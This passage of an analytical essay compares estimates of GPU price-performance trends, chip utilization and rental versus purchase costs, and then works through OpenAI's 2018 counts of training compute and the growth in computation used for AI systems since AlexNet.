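A trend through all GPUs tracks the typical chip, while AI Impacts tracked the best-value chips. These can grow at different rates for a long time if poor-value chips are catching up. At Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rates, speed per dollar would have risen about 70-fold for the typical GPU over 15 years and 34-fold for the best, so the ratio between the best and the typical would have halved. Both trends are valid, but the trend for the best chips is more relevant to someone who can buy any chip on the market, because the trend through all GPUs overstates how fast their options improved.

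The difference between 2.95 and 3.8 years is harder to explain, because both figures are for the best chips at release. The datasets contain different GPUs and cover different years. AI Impacts left out the steep fall before late 2007, whereas Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data starts in 2006. AI Impacts' series also stops in January 2020, after more than two years without a new minimum, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's continues into 2021. Both differences in dates would make AI Impacts' trend look slower. But starting the release-price series in 2011 adds only about 0.3 years to the doubling time, so dates probably don't explain the whole difference.

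Using active prices instead of release prices adds another year, much of it because Bergal's active series started from such a low price in March 2011. A constant discount would have lowered the whole series without changing its slope.

The choice of precision can matter more than any of these steps. Bergal's doubling times for half-precision fused multiply-adds, the operation that Tensor Cores perform, are 1.2 to 1.4 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted them because they thought the trend rested on about nine data points. Precision also changes which chip offers the best value. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card had the best single-precision value of any chip, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card when both used 4-bit integers.

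### Gaming cards and data-centre chips

The GPU with the lowest price per FLOPS is usually a gaming card, but large AI laboratories mostly don't train on those. They split big models across many chips that constantly exchange data, so they pay extra for memory and fast connections, which FLOPS per dollar doesn't measure. Epoch AI found that machine-learning GPUs had historically offered less single-precision speed per dollar than other GPUs, although their price-performance improved slightly faster, doubling every 2.1 years compared with 2.5.

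Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 GPUs from 2007 to 2025, all of them Nvidia data-centre models. Half-precision speed grew 62% a year and release prices grew 15%, so speed per dollar grew about 41% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. Single-precision speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Prices are in nominal dollars, so adjusting for inflation would make the growth somewhat faster. They are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia typically publishes no prices for its top chips and big customers negotiate their own. The researchers had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the speed-per-dollar calculation.

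Epoch AI had estimated growth of 30% a year for both precisions in its earlier analyses. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's wider range of devices and partly to its treatment of Tensor Cores. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores, so neither trend includes the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues used whichever was faster on each chip, so their trend includes the jump.

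Their approach better describes what a buyer got between 2007 and 2025, but it includes a jump in speed that is a poor guide to later years. They say that half-precision circuits and then Tensor Cores raised half-precision speed roughly tenfold. At 41% a year, speed per dollar grows about 470-fold over 18 years. Dividing that by ten leaves 47-fold growth, or 24% a year. This calculation is crude, since designers would otherwise have used the chip space for something else, but it suggests that AI Impacts was right to worry about a "catching up" effect.

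### The 2026 figure

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is faster again: performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 AI chips, and for each quarter it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance x units sold) / sum of (price x units sold)

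This is an average across all chips bought, weighted by spending, so it can rise without any chip becoming cheaper. Epoch AI assigned most chips a single price for the whole period. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200, for example, barely changed during 2025, and only because of the inflation adjustment. Nearly all the growth came from buyers switching to newer chips. The average grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, when Nvidia's H100 and H200 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to the Blackwell generation. Because the twelve quarters of data include only one such switch, the estimated growth rate depends a lot on how the trend line is fitted. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

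Epoch AI also measured performance differently, multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision therefore gains nothing, but Tensor Core performance counts in full. Prices cover only the accelerator, whereas Epoch AI had earlier included each GPU's share of the server cost. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

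Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year, over roughly nine years, which suggests that the 49% isn't just a result of the short period. But the P100 came out a year before Tensor Cores, so this comparison includes the same one-off jump.

### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives the 49% figure, but the sales data behind it ends in 2025. Memory, which AI chips use a lot of, has since become scarce. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on major AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

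*Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the increase would in many cases apply to servers shipping from early 2027, and that Amazon had already raised its GPU prices by 20%. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that manufacturers were raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts. If performance per dollar is otherwise growing 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress and a 45% rise about eleven. If it is growing 15% a year, as in AI Impacts' active-price trend, a 15% price rise cancels a full year of progress.

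There are also signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November, describes a sudden oversupply. If rental rates keep falling while purchase prices rise, pricing computation by rental and by purchase will give opposite trends for 2026. Epoch AI's method could miss both changes, because it uses purchase prices and holds most of them fixed.

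### Which slowdown survives

The claim has held up best in its narrow form, that the retail price of the cheapest single-precision computing fell slowly between 2011 and early 2020, at a rate of roughly tenfold every 12 to 17 years. The later studies didn't track retail prices over time, so they don't directly test the 17-year figure. For release prices, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's best-value series gives a tenfold time of 9.8 years, and the upper end of its interval is just below AI Impacts' 12.5 years.

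Whether computing in general slowed down depends on the baseline. AI Impacts estimated that price-performance had improved tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century, and even the 2026 rate, tenfold in just under six years, is slower than that. But the AI Impacts estimate rested mostly on MIPS. The long-run trend in FLOPS per dollar was tenfold in 7.7 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's estimate for all GPUs, 8.2 years with an interval of 7.5 to 9.0, is consistent with no slowdown from that trend.

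Later estimates contradict the version of the slowdown that matters most for forecasting AI, in which the price-performance of training hardware was improving only tenfold every 12 or 17 years. For data-centre chips, the estimates of the time needed for a tenfold improvement range from just under six years to about eight and a half. The exception is memory bandwidth, which limits how quickly a chip can fetch the numbers it works on. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew less than 8% a year, or tenfold in about 30 years.

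## Peak speed, numeric precision and utilization

Nearly all the price trends so far use a chip's theoretical peak speed divided by its price. To estimate the price of a useful training operation, a forecaster must choose one of the chip's several peak speeds, estimate how much of it a real program reaches, and decide whose price to count. Each choice can change the result by a factor of two or more. When Cotra revisited her choices in 2022, her estimate of FLOP per dollar rose almost tenfold, although she still expected hardware to improve at the same rate.

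### How a chip gets its listed speed

The theoretical peak in a chip's specifications is the product of three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units x operations per unit per cycle x cycles per second

AI Impacts illustrates how to calculate peak speed with Nvidia's K40, an older data-centre GPU. The K40 has 960 double-precision units, in 15 blocks of 64. In each cycle, or tick of the chip's clock, a unit can complete one fused multiply-add, which counts as two operations. The clock runs at 745 million cycles a second. Multiplying 960 by 2 by 745 million gives 1.43 x 10^12 FLOP/s, the figure on Nvidia's data sheet. The K40 also has 2,880 single-precision units, so its single-precision peak is three times as high.

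The calculation assumes that every unit starts a new multiply-add on every cycle, which doesn't happen in real programs. It also depends on how operations are counted. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that some people count a multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Someone who counts it as one in a model's training requirement and as two in a chip's speed will underestimate the cost of training by half.

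### Precision and Tensor Cores

A chip's peak speed can vary greatly with the kind of operation. Nvidia's V100, the chip on which Cotra's report bases its starting level, has 5,120 ordinary cores and 640 Tensor Cores, according to Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*. In each cycle, an ordinary core can do one multiply-add in single precision or two in half precision, while a Tensor Core does 64 in half precision. The chip runs at up to about 1.53 billion cycles a second.

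| Type of operation | Operations per cycle | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 5,120 x 2 | 15.7 teraFLOP/s |
| Half precision, ordinary cores | 5,120 x 4 | 31.3 teraFLOP/s |
| Half precision, Tensor Cores | 640 x 128 | 125 teraFLOP/s |

A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second. The V100's price per operation is eight times lower on its Tensor Cores than in single precision. A buyer only gets the lower price if the program consists mostly of multiply-adds and can run on less precise numbers. Neural network training largely meets both conditions, especially since Tensor Cores can also work in mixed precision, doing part of each calculation in 16 bits and part in 32.

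Operations on shorter numbers are cheaper because the circuits that multiply the numbers take up less of the chip, and the same wires can carry more of them per second. But half-precision circuits share the chip with single-precision circuits, and AI Impacts had the impression that half-precision operations could already have been much cheaper in 2020 if designers had devoted an entire chip to them.

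The "catching up" that AI Impacts suspected could account for much of a half-precision trend. Suppose that all circuits become 30% more cost-effective each year, and that over five years designers increase half precision's share of the chip from 10% to 40%. Half-precision speed per dollar then grows 3.7-fold from better technology and fourfold from the extra space, or about 15-fold in total. At that rate it grows tenfold every 4.3 years, while the underlying technology takes 8.8 years to improve tenfold. Designers can't repeat the shift, because giving half precision the whole chip would add only another factor of 2.5. Extending the five-year trend for another decade would therefore overestimate speed per dollar at the end of that decade by a factor of at least six.

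These numbers are invented, but they give a pace close to the one Bergal found for half-precision multiply-adds. *Trends in GPU price performance*, Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs, found that half precision improved only slightly faster than single precision. This doesn't rule out catching up, because Epoch AI treated Tensor Cores separately and most of the shift probably occurred there.

### How much of the peak a training run reaches

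*Transformative AI and Compute* gives three main reasons why utilization stays well below 100%. Arithmetic units sit idle until numbers arrive from memory or other chips. Some of the work can't be divided evenly, so ten chips with a peak of 10 teraFLOP/s each don't deliver 100 teraFLOP/s. And the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip rarely finds the best arrangement.

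Cotra's report, as quoted by Hadshar, attributed roughly 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU to communication, meaning moving data to its arithmetic units.

Cotra assumed a utilization of about one third in 2020, and OpenAI had assumed 33% for GPUs in 2018. Companies have since published figures for several large runs:

| Training run | Year | Hardware | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
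| Google's PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38% to 43% |
| ByteDance's MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The Megatron-LM figure is for a single chip, which spent no time waiting for others, so a large cluster running the same software would have had lower utilization. Since 2022, most large training runs have achieved around 40% or a little more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes 40% for training runs up to the end of 2027.

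A utilization figure is meaningful only with the peak it is measured against. The 39% for Llama 4 is relative to the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. But Meta trained the largest Llama 4 model in 8-bit precision, which doubles the H100's peak, so the same run used about 20% of the 8-bit peak. By either measure, each chip performed about 390 teraFLOP/s of useful work. A forecaster gets the correct cost per operation by multiplying each percentage by its own peak, but multiplying 39% by the 8-bit peak would halve the estimated cost of training.

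### Is the gap between peak and actual speed constant?

Tracking prices with peak speeds relies on AI Impacts' assumption that peak speeds exceed actual speeds by a roughly constant factor. Slow trends are sensitive to even modest changes in that factor. If peak speed per dollar grows tenfold every 17 years, as AI Impacts estimated for single precision, it gains 0.53 orders of magnitude in nine years. If utilization rises from a third to a half over those nine years, useful speed per dollar gains another 0.18 orders of magnitude, and tenfold growth takes just under 13 years. If utilization falls by the same factor, tenfold growth takes about 25 years. A fast trend changes much less. At 49% a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate, the same rise in utilization shortens the time for tenfold growth only from 5.8 years to 5.2.

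The published figures show no fall in utilization, even though memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Epoch AI found that the computing speed of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1. Over nine years, speed would grow 15-fold and bandwidth less than fivefold, leaving each operation with under a third of its earlier bandwidth. The utilization of a program limited by memory bandwidth would fall by the same proportion. Engineers presumably prevented this by repeatedly rewriting their software to move less data. Chip makers also responded to the gap. When Nvidia replaced the V100 with the A100, it roughly doubled memory bandwidth, the speed of the connections between chips, and Tensor Core speed, but barely improved single-precision speed.

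AI Impacts' own data provides a partial test of the assumption. Its Passmark scores, which came from running the GPUs, had a tenfold time of 12 years between 2011 and 2017, within the 10 to 16 years it found for theoretical peaks. If the gap had widened or narrowed a lot over that period, the Passmark figure should have fallen outside that range. The test is weak, though, because the range is wide enough that a change of about 30% in the gap over those six years could have gone undetected, and because Passmark tests graphics rather than training.

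The assumption is least safe for Tensor Cores. They quadrupled the V100's advertised half-precision speed, but in a January 2020 blog post quoted by AI Impacts, Grigory Sapunov wrote that it was unclear how to approach that peak, and that he knew of nobody who had achieved so large a speed-up on real tasks. If programs at first used Tensor Cores less fully than older circuits, the fastest of Bergal's trends overstates how quickly useful computation became cheaper. Some of that improvement would have come later through rising utilization, which peak speeds don't measure.

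### Purchase price, rental price and internal cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers laboratories that buy chips, rent them, or belong to a company that designs its own. Its dataset contains 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices for 24 types of hardware. For purchased hardware, the study adds the cost of servers and networking to the price of the chips. It then counts only the value the equipment loses as a cost of the training run, since chips can be reused until they fail or become obsolete. For Google's own chips, it estimates their production cost.

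In AI Impacts' early comparisons, renting computing speed cost roughly a hundred times as much as buying it. In 2015, AI Impacts found that Amazon charged $1.17 an hour for a machine with a measured speed of 97.5 gigaFLOPS, or $0.012 per gigaFLOPS for each hour. Over three years, a reasonable working life for purchased hardware, that comes to about $316, compared with $3 to buy the same speed. *Current FLOPS prices*, also by AI Impacts, reports that by October 2017 the hourly price had fallen to $0.621 for a customer who paid for three years in advance.

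These figures exaggerate the premium for renting because the Amazon machine had ordinary processors and AI Impacts compared it with GPUs. The machine's measured speed was also doubtful. It came from a 2015 benchmark result, and AI Impacts thought the hardware might since have become up to twice as fast and the benchmark might underestimate performance by up to a factor of ten. At the machine's price of $0.621 an hour, three years of one gigaFLOPS cost about $167 (AI Impacts' figure of $158 seems to come from rounding the hourly cost per gigaFLOPS to $0.006). Applying both corrections in full would reduce this to about $8, still far above the $0.03 for the cheapest GPU.

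AI Impacts used the same method for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for machine learning. In February 2018 Google began renting out a four-chip unit with a peak speed of 180 teraFLOPS, at $6.50 an hour. Three years' rent comes to $171,000, so the unit provides about 1 gigaFLOPS per dollar. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* concluded that TPUs were not competitive with the cheapest GPUs, or even with the cheapest cloud computing.

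Converting these prices to FLOP per dollar makes them easier to compare. Apart from the Amazon machine, the figures below assume 100% of peak.

| Way of paying | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Rented Amazon machine, 2017 | 5.7 x 10^14 |
| Rented TPU, 2018 | 1.0 x 10^17 |
| Rented V100, on demand at $3.06 an hour | 1.5 x 10^17 |
| Rented V100, interruptible at $0.61 to $0.93 an hour | 4.8 to 7.4 x 10^17 |
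| Cheapest GPU of 2017, bought and used for three years | 3.2 x 10^18 |

The V100 prices come from Cloudmaven and cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Interruptible machines are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. The TPU was only about a third worse than an on-demand V100, which is a closer competitor to it than a gaming card is. The gaming card's figure leaves out the rest of the computer, electricity and idle time. Electricity probably adds little. *Transformative AI and Compute* estimates that it costs $6,800 a year for A100 hardware priced at $200,000 to $300,000 (prices that fit an eight-chip server), or 7% to 10% of the purchase price over three years.

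The Register's *Revealed* (2017) reported that Google had aimed for its first TPU to have ten times the cost-performance of GPUs and believed it had succeeded, although newer GPUs had since overtaken the ones used in the comparison. That TPU could only run trained models, so the claim doesn't directly contradict AI Impacts' figure for a later TPU that could also train them. The contrast still puzzled AI Impacts, which guessed in a reply to a reader under its 2017 page that Google's cloud price was high relative to its internal price.

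Later estimates support that guess, though the advantage is much smaller than tenfold. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on servers for each H100's worth of computing speed, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000, or 1.6 to 1.8 times as much. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* points to Nvidia's relatively high profit margin, which a company with its own chips largely avoids paying.

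### The report's starting level

Cotra began with the price of renting a V100, which she put at about $1 an hour. With the Tensor Core peak and a utilization of one third, a dollar buys

125 x 10^12 FLOP/s x 1/3 x 3,600 seconds = 1.5 x 10^17 FLOP

The model used a rounder figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020. Under the assumption that this would double every 2.5 years, the figure for 2025 is 4 x 10^17. The difference between 1.5 x 10^17 and 10^17 is small compared with the uncertainty in the price. The $1 price used in the calculation was near the interruptible rate, and the on-demand rate of about $3 gives only 5 x 10^16.

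This starting level can't have come from AI Impacts' record of the cheapest hardware. At one-third utilization, AI Impacts' $0.03 per gigaFLOPS implies about 10^18 FLOP per dollar over three years, ten times the model's figure. A forecaster could still have combined Cotra's level with AI Impacts' growth rate, since the two are separate inputs.

### The 2022 correction

Cotra wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her estimate for 2020 should have been nearly ten times higher. She multiplied it by 2.5 for a better chip, 2.5 for the discounts that big companies get, and 1.5 for better utilization, which gives a combined factor of 9.4.

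| Change | Factor | FLOP per dollar, 2020 | FLOP per dollar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 1.0 x 10^17 | 4.0 x 10^17 |
| A100 instead of V100 | 2.5 | 2.5 x 10^17 | 1.0 x 10^18 |
| Bulk price instead of $1 an hour | 2.5 | 6.3 x 10^17 | 2.5 x 10^18 |
| Utilization of 50% instead of 33% | 1.5 | 9.4 x 10^17 | 3.8 x 10^18 |

Cotra gave a range of 2 to 3 for each of the first two factors, so the whole correction could be between 6 and 13.5.

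The change from the V100 to the A100 is mostly a matter of timing. Cotra wrote that the V100 had been the most advanced chip publicly available but was on its way out, and that the A100, 2 to 3 times more powerful per dollar, came out almost immediately after her report. The model assumes smooth growth, but hardware improves in steps, so a starting point just before a 2.5x step differs from one just after it by 3.3 years of growth at the model's rate. According to the passages Hadshar quotes, the 2020 report had already cited the A100 as evidence that hardware might be improving faster than the recent trend. Using the A100 for both the growth rate and the starting level is legitimate only if the improvement from the V100 to the A100 isn't counted again as growth after 2020.

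The discount for big companies has the least evidence behind it. Cotra wrote that they pay 2 to 3 times less than the V100's rental price of about $1 an hour. That would bring the price down to around $0.40, below even the cheapest interruptible price on Cloudmaven's list. A company that owns its hardware could reach this price because it pays no cloud provider's margin and can keep its chips busy for years. Three years at $0.40 an hour comes to about $10,500 per chip, including the building and electricity. But Dean estimates that Google's advantage over other large buyers is less than twofold, and that advantage comes from designing its own chips rather than from buying in bulk.

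Utilization doesn't really belong in a correction to the 2020 level. Cotra wrote that one third was in line with what people were achieving when she made the estimate. Utilization rose to around 50% afterwards, so the rise was growth that the model missed rather than an error about 2020. The 50% figure may also be a little high. Published runs more typically reached 40% to 46%, which gives a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 instead of 1.5. There is little more to gain, since utilization can't exceed 100%.

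An independent estimate for 2025 falls between Cotra's original figure and her corrected one. Dean puts the 2025 total cost of ownership at $25,000 for each H100's worth of computing. At 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s for three years, this works out to about 1.5 x 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly four times Cotra's original figure and two fifths of her corrected one. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 would bring the estimate somewhat closer to the corrected figure. Five years of use instead of three, with no extra costs, would raise it to 2.5 x 10^18.

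### Errors in level and errors in rate

Cotra described the change as a one-time increase to the starting point and kept the 2.5-year doubling time. With a fixed growth rate, a starting level that is 9.4 times too low stays 9.4 times too low every year until the model reaches its ceiling on hardware progress. This error delays any given price by log2(9.4) x 2.5, or about 8 years. It delays the forecast date of transformative AI by less, because rising spending and better algorithms also help make up the missing factor.

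An error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. If a forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years but it actually doubles every 3.5, the forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.5 after five years, which a change in rental price could easily hide. After 28 years the error is as large as Cotra's whole correction, and after 50 years it exceeds a factor of 50. The choice of chip, price and utilization therefore matters more than the choice between two plausible trends when forecasting the next few years, but the trend matters at least as much when forecasting to 2050 or beyond.

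## OpenAI's count of computation in published training runs

Forecasters need to know how much computation developers use to train a system, as well as the price of computation. The main early source on the amount used is *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published for OpenAI on 16 May 2018. They estimated the training compute of 15 systems from 2012 to 2017 and tried to count the operations that chips actually performed, not the theoretical peak.

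### Which systems OpenAI counted

OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of computation for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. The main graph, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows these systems:

- Images: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and Xception, which all classify pictures, and a paper on visualizing what such networks learn.
- Language and speech: Seq2Seq and Google's Neural Machine Translation, which translate text, and the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2.
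- Games: DQN, which plays Atari games, OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches of Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.
- Training and design methods: Dropout and Neural Architecture Search.

At least one of them, DQN, doesn't fit the rule, because it didn't use a lot of computation for its time. It dates from 2013, the year after AlexNet, but OpenAI estimates that its training took about 200 times less computation. Including such a low point near the start of the series makes the fitted line steeper.

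OpenAI also listed six important results that used little computation and left them out of the trend. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind later language models. OpenAI estimated that its training run used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a twenty-thousandth of the estimate for AlphaGo Zero from the same year.

### Two ways to count AlexNet's operations

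AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. OpenAI estimated its training compute in two ways. The first is to count the operations in the model:

operations = multiply-adds per example x 2 x 3 x examples x passes through the data

The 2 is there because OpenAI counted a multiply-add as two operations. The 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computation. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, 90 times over. OpenAI's total was 4.7 x 10^17 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (These rounded inputs actually multiply to 4.9 x 10^17.)

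The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of GPUs x peak speed x training time x utilization

The AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 x 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI used 5.5 days in its calculation and assumed 33% utilization, based on its own experience. This gives about 5.0 x 10^17 operations, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% more than the first method's estimate.

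OpenAI could count operations directly for most of the papers and used GPU time for the rest. Where possible it did both, and in most cases it also confirmed the figures with the papers' authors. Its published calculations, in petaflop/s-days, are as follows:

| System | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | | 0.0021 |
| Visualizing networks | | 0.0062 |
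| DQN | 0.000027 | |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| ResNet | 0.117 | |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Xception | | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |
| Neural Machine Translation | | 79 |

For the five systems with both figures, the two methods' estimates differ by at most a factor of about 1.4, well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. Dividing the counted operations by the number the hardware could have performed at peak speed during training also gives an implied utilization to compare with the assumed one. This is 30% to 32% for AlexNet, Seq2Seq and VGG, 23% for the architecture search, and 63% for Deep Speech 2, for which OpenAI had assumed 50%. A third is therefore a fair typical value, but it can be wrong by nearly a factor of two for a single system.

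A later OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), contains a larger discrepancy. It attributes to *AI and compute* an estimate of 4.0 x 10^19 operations for Seq2Seq, about five times what either method gives in the table. The 2018 analysis ignored ensembles, in which developers train several copies of a model and combine their outputs, so an ensemble of five would explain the gap.

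### What counts as one training run

The estimates for the largest systems depend more on what OpenAI included than on arithmetic. In the architecture search, a program designed and tested 12,800 networks. OpenAI counted the training of all of them, which gives 22 petaflop/s-days by the first method. Training one of these networks took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of what AlexNet took. For most of the other systems, OpenAI counted the training of a single network and none of the experiments that preceded it.

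OpenAI's translation estimate includes a guess about a model that the paper didn't fully describe. The hardware calculation (96 GPUs for nine days) gives only about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI multiplied this by about 32 to estimate the computation for the version that Google used in its products. That version trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times more computation, and 32 is the geometric mean of 10 and 100. Even on OpenAI's own assumptions, the true factor could be three times higher or lower, a range as wide as its stated margin of error. Hernandez and Brown used the Transformer paper's figure for the same system, 1.4 x 10^20 operations, which is about 50 times lower than the 2018 estimate.

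The counts for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also depend on whether training computation includes self-play. Both systems learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, and choosing the moves in those games takes far more computation than adjusting the network afterwards. The OpenAI post has no worked calculation for either system. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown report that OpenAI's estimate for AlphaZero was 4.4 times lower, or about 420 petaflop/s-days (3.7 x 10^22 operations). A table by Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 x 10^20 operations, more than 300 times less. An error of that size in hardware or utilization is unlikely, so the lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games.

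Including self-play makes sense for a forecast of affordability, because a developer must pay for the games as well as the training updates. But it also means the trend partly reflects a change in the kind of project. Most early entries are single networks that learned from a fixed set of examples, while the largest later entries include a search through thousands of designs and two systems that generated their own data.

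### Checking the 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days by AlexNet's 0.0058 gives about 320,000, or 18.3 doublings. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, so these doublings took 61 months, or 3.3 months each. OpenAI's line of best fit, which uses all 15 systems, gives a doubling time of 3.43 months.

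Errors within OpenAI's margin don't change this much. If the ratio between the two systems is wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time is between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of the last system matters more:

| Last system | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Growth since AlexNet | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 31 | 5,300x | 4.0 months | 7.8x |
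| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 320,000x | 3.3 months | 12x |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | about 420 | 73,000x | 3.9 months | 8.4x |

A fitted line is more stable than a calculation from two points. But if DeepMind had not built AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI would have reported about 70,000-fold growth. Growth would have been very fast under any of these choices.

The 300,000-fold increase had already happened by October 2017, but later writers often attach it to a longer period, which also causes confusion. Hernandez and Brown give the period as 2012 to 2018, and Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, gives it as "the last seven years". Growth of 300,000-fold over seven years would mean a doubling time of 4.6 months.

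### The corrected figures

OpenAI changed the doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.4 only because of rounding, but it also corrected its comparison with Moore's law. The original text, which AI Impacts preserves, described Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase since 2012. The revised comparison gives a doubling every two years and a 7-fold increase, with a footnote labelled "correction". Two years is the usual figure, while 18 months is a popular version that refers loosely to computer performance.

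The correction makes the recent growth in training compute look more exceptional, with a doubling rate about seven times that of Moore's law instead of about five. Hao's headline, that the computation needed was rising "seven times faster than ever before", relies on the revised comparison.

### More chips, for longer

OpenAI divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning, which made all of the results in the graph difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak of 1 to 2 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each at 5 to 10 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

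During this third period, researchers ran into a limit on how many chips they could usefully employ. In data parallelism, the most common arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the chips then combine their results into one adjustment. With more chips, each adjustment draws on more examples, but beyond some point the extra examples barely improve it. In 2016 and 2017 researchers raised this limit, at least for some applications, by learning to train with very large batches of examples and by adopting methods such as architecture search and self-play, whose work divides easily between chips. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

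OpenAI ranked this growing use of parallel chips, and the willingness to pay for it, above better hardware as a cause of the trend. The post doesn't calculate how much each contributed, but its worked examples allow a rough estimate. AlexNet's developers used 2 GPUs at 1.58 teraFLOP/s each for 5.5 days, while the architecture search used 800 GPUs at 4.2 teraFLOP/s each for 28 days.

| | AlexNet | Architecture search | Increase | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
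|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400x | 70% |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1x | 19% |
| Peak speed per GPU | 1.58 teraFLOP/s | 4.2 teraFLOP/s | 2.7x | 11% |

This comparison is consistent with OpenAI's ranking of the causes, and it adds longer training, which OpenAI didn't mention. But it covers only one pair of systems, and architecture search is unusually easy to spread over many chips. Speed per GPU also isn't the same as speed per dollar, since a faster GPU may cost more.

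Hernandez and Brown later split the trend into hardware efficiency and a combination of spending and parallelism. They assumed that hardware improved at the rate of Moore's law and assigned the rest of the growth to spending and parallelism. They combined these two because a researcher needs both the money for more GPUs and a way to use them productively, which is a scientific problem. If that scientific problem limited training runs before 2016, some of the rapid growth that followed came from developers spending what they could already afford. That growth would be a poor guide to how fast budgets grow once the limit is gone.

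### Whether the trend would continue

OpenAI gave several reasons to think that training runs could keep growing. New companies were designing chips specifically for AI, and developers could combine different methods of using chips in parallel. Companies used most of their neural-network computation to run finished models, and could switch some of those chips to training if it were profitable enough. The world also spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, far more than the largest training runs cost. But OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and that physics would limit their efficiency.

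OpenAI concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue. OpenAI thought the growth in training computation could last several more years given enough economic incentive, but warned that past trends couldn't show how long it would last.

Carey reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. At a 3.4-month doubling time, that would have meant another 200,000-fold increase. Carey calculated that private companies would be unable to afford it.

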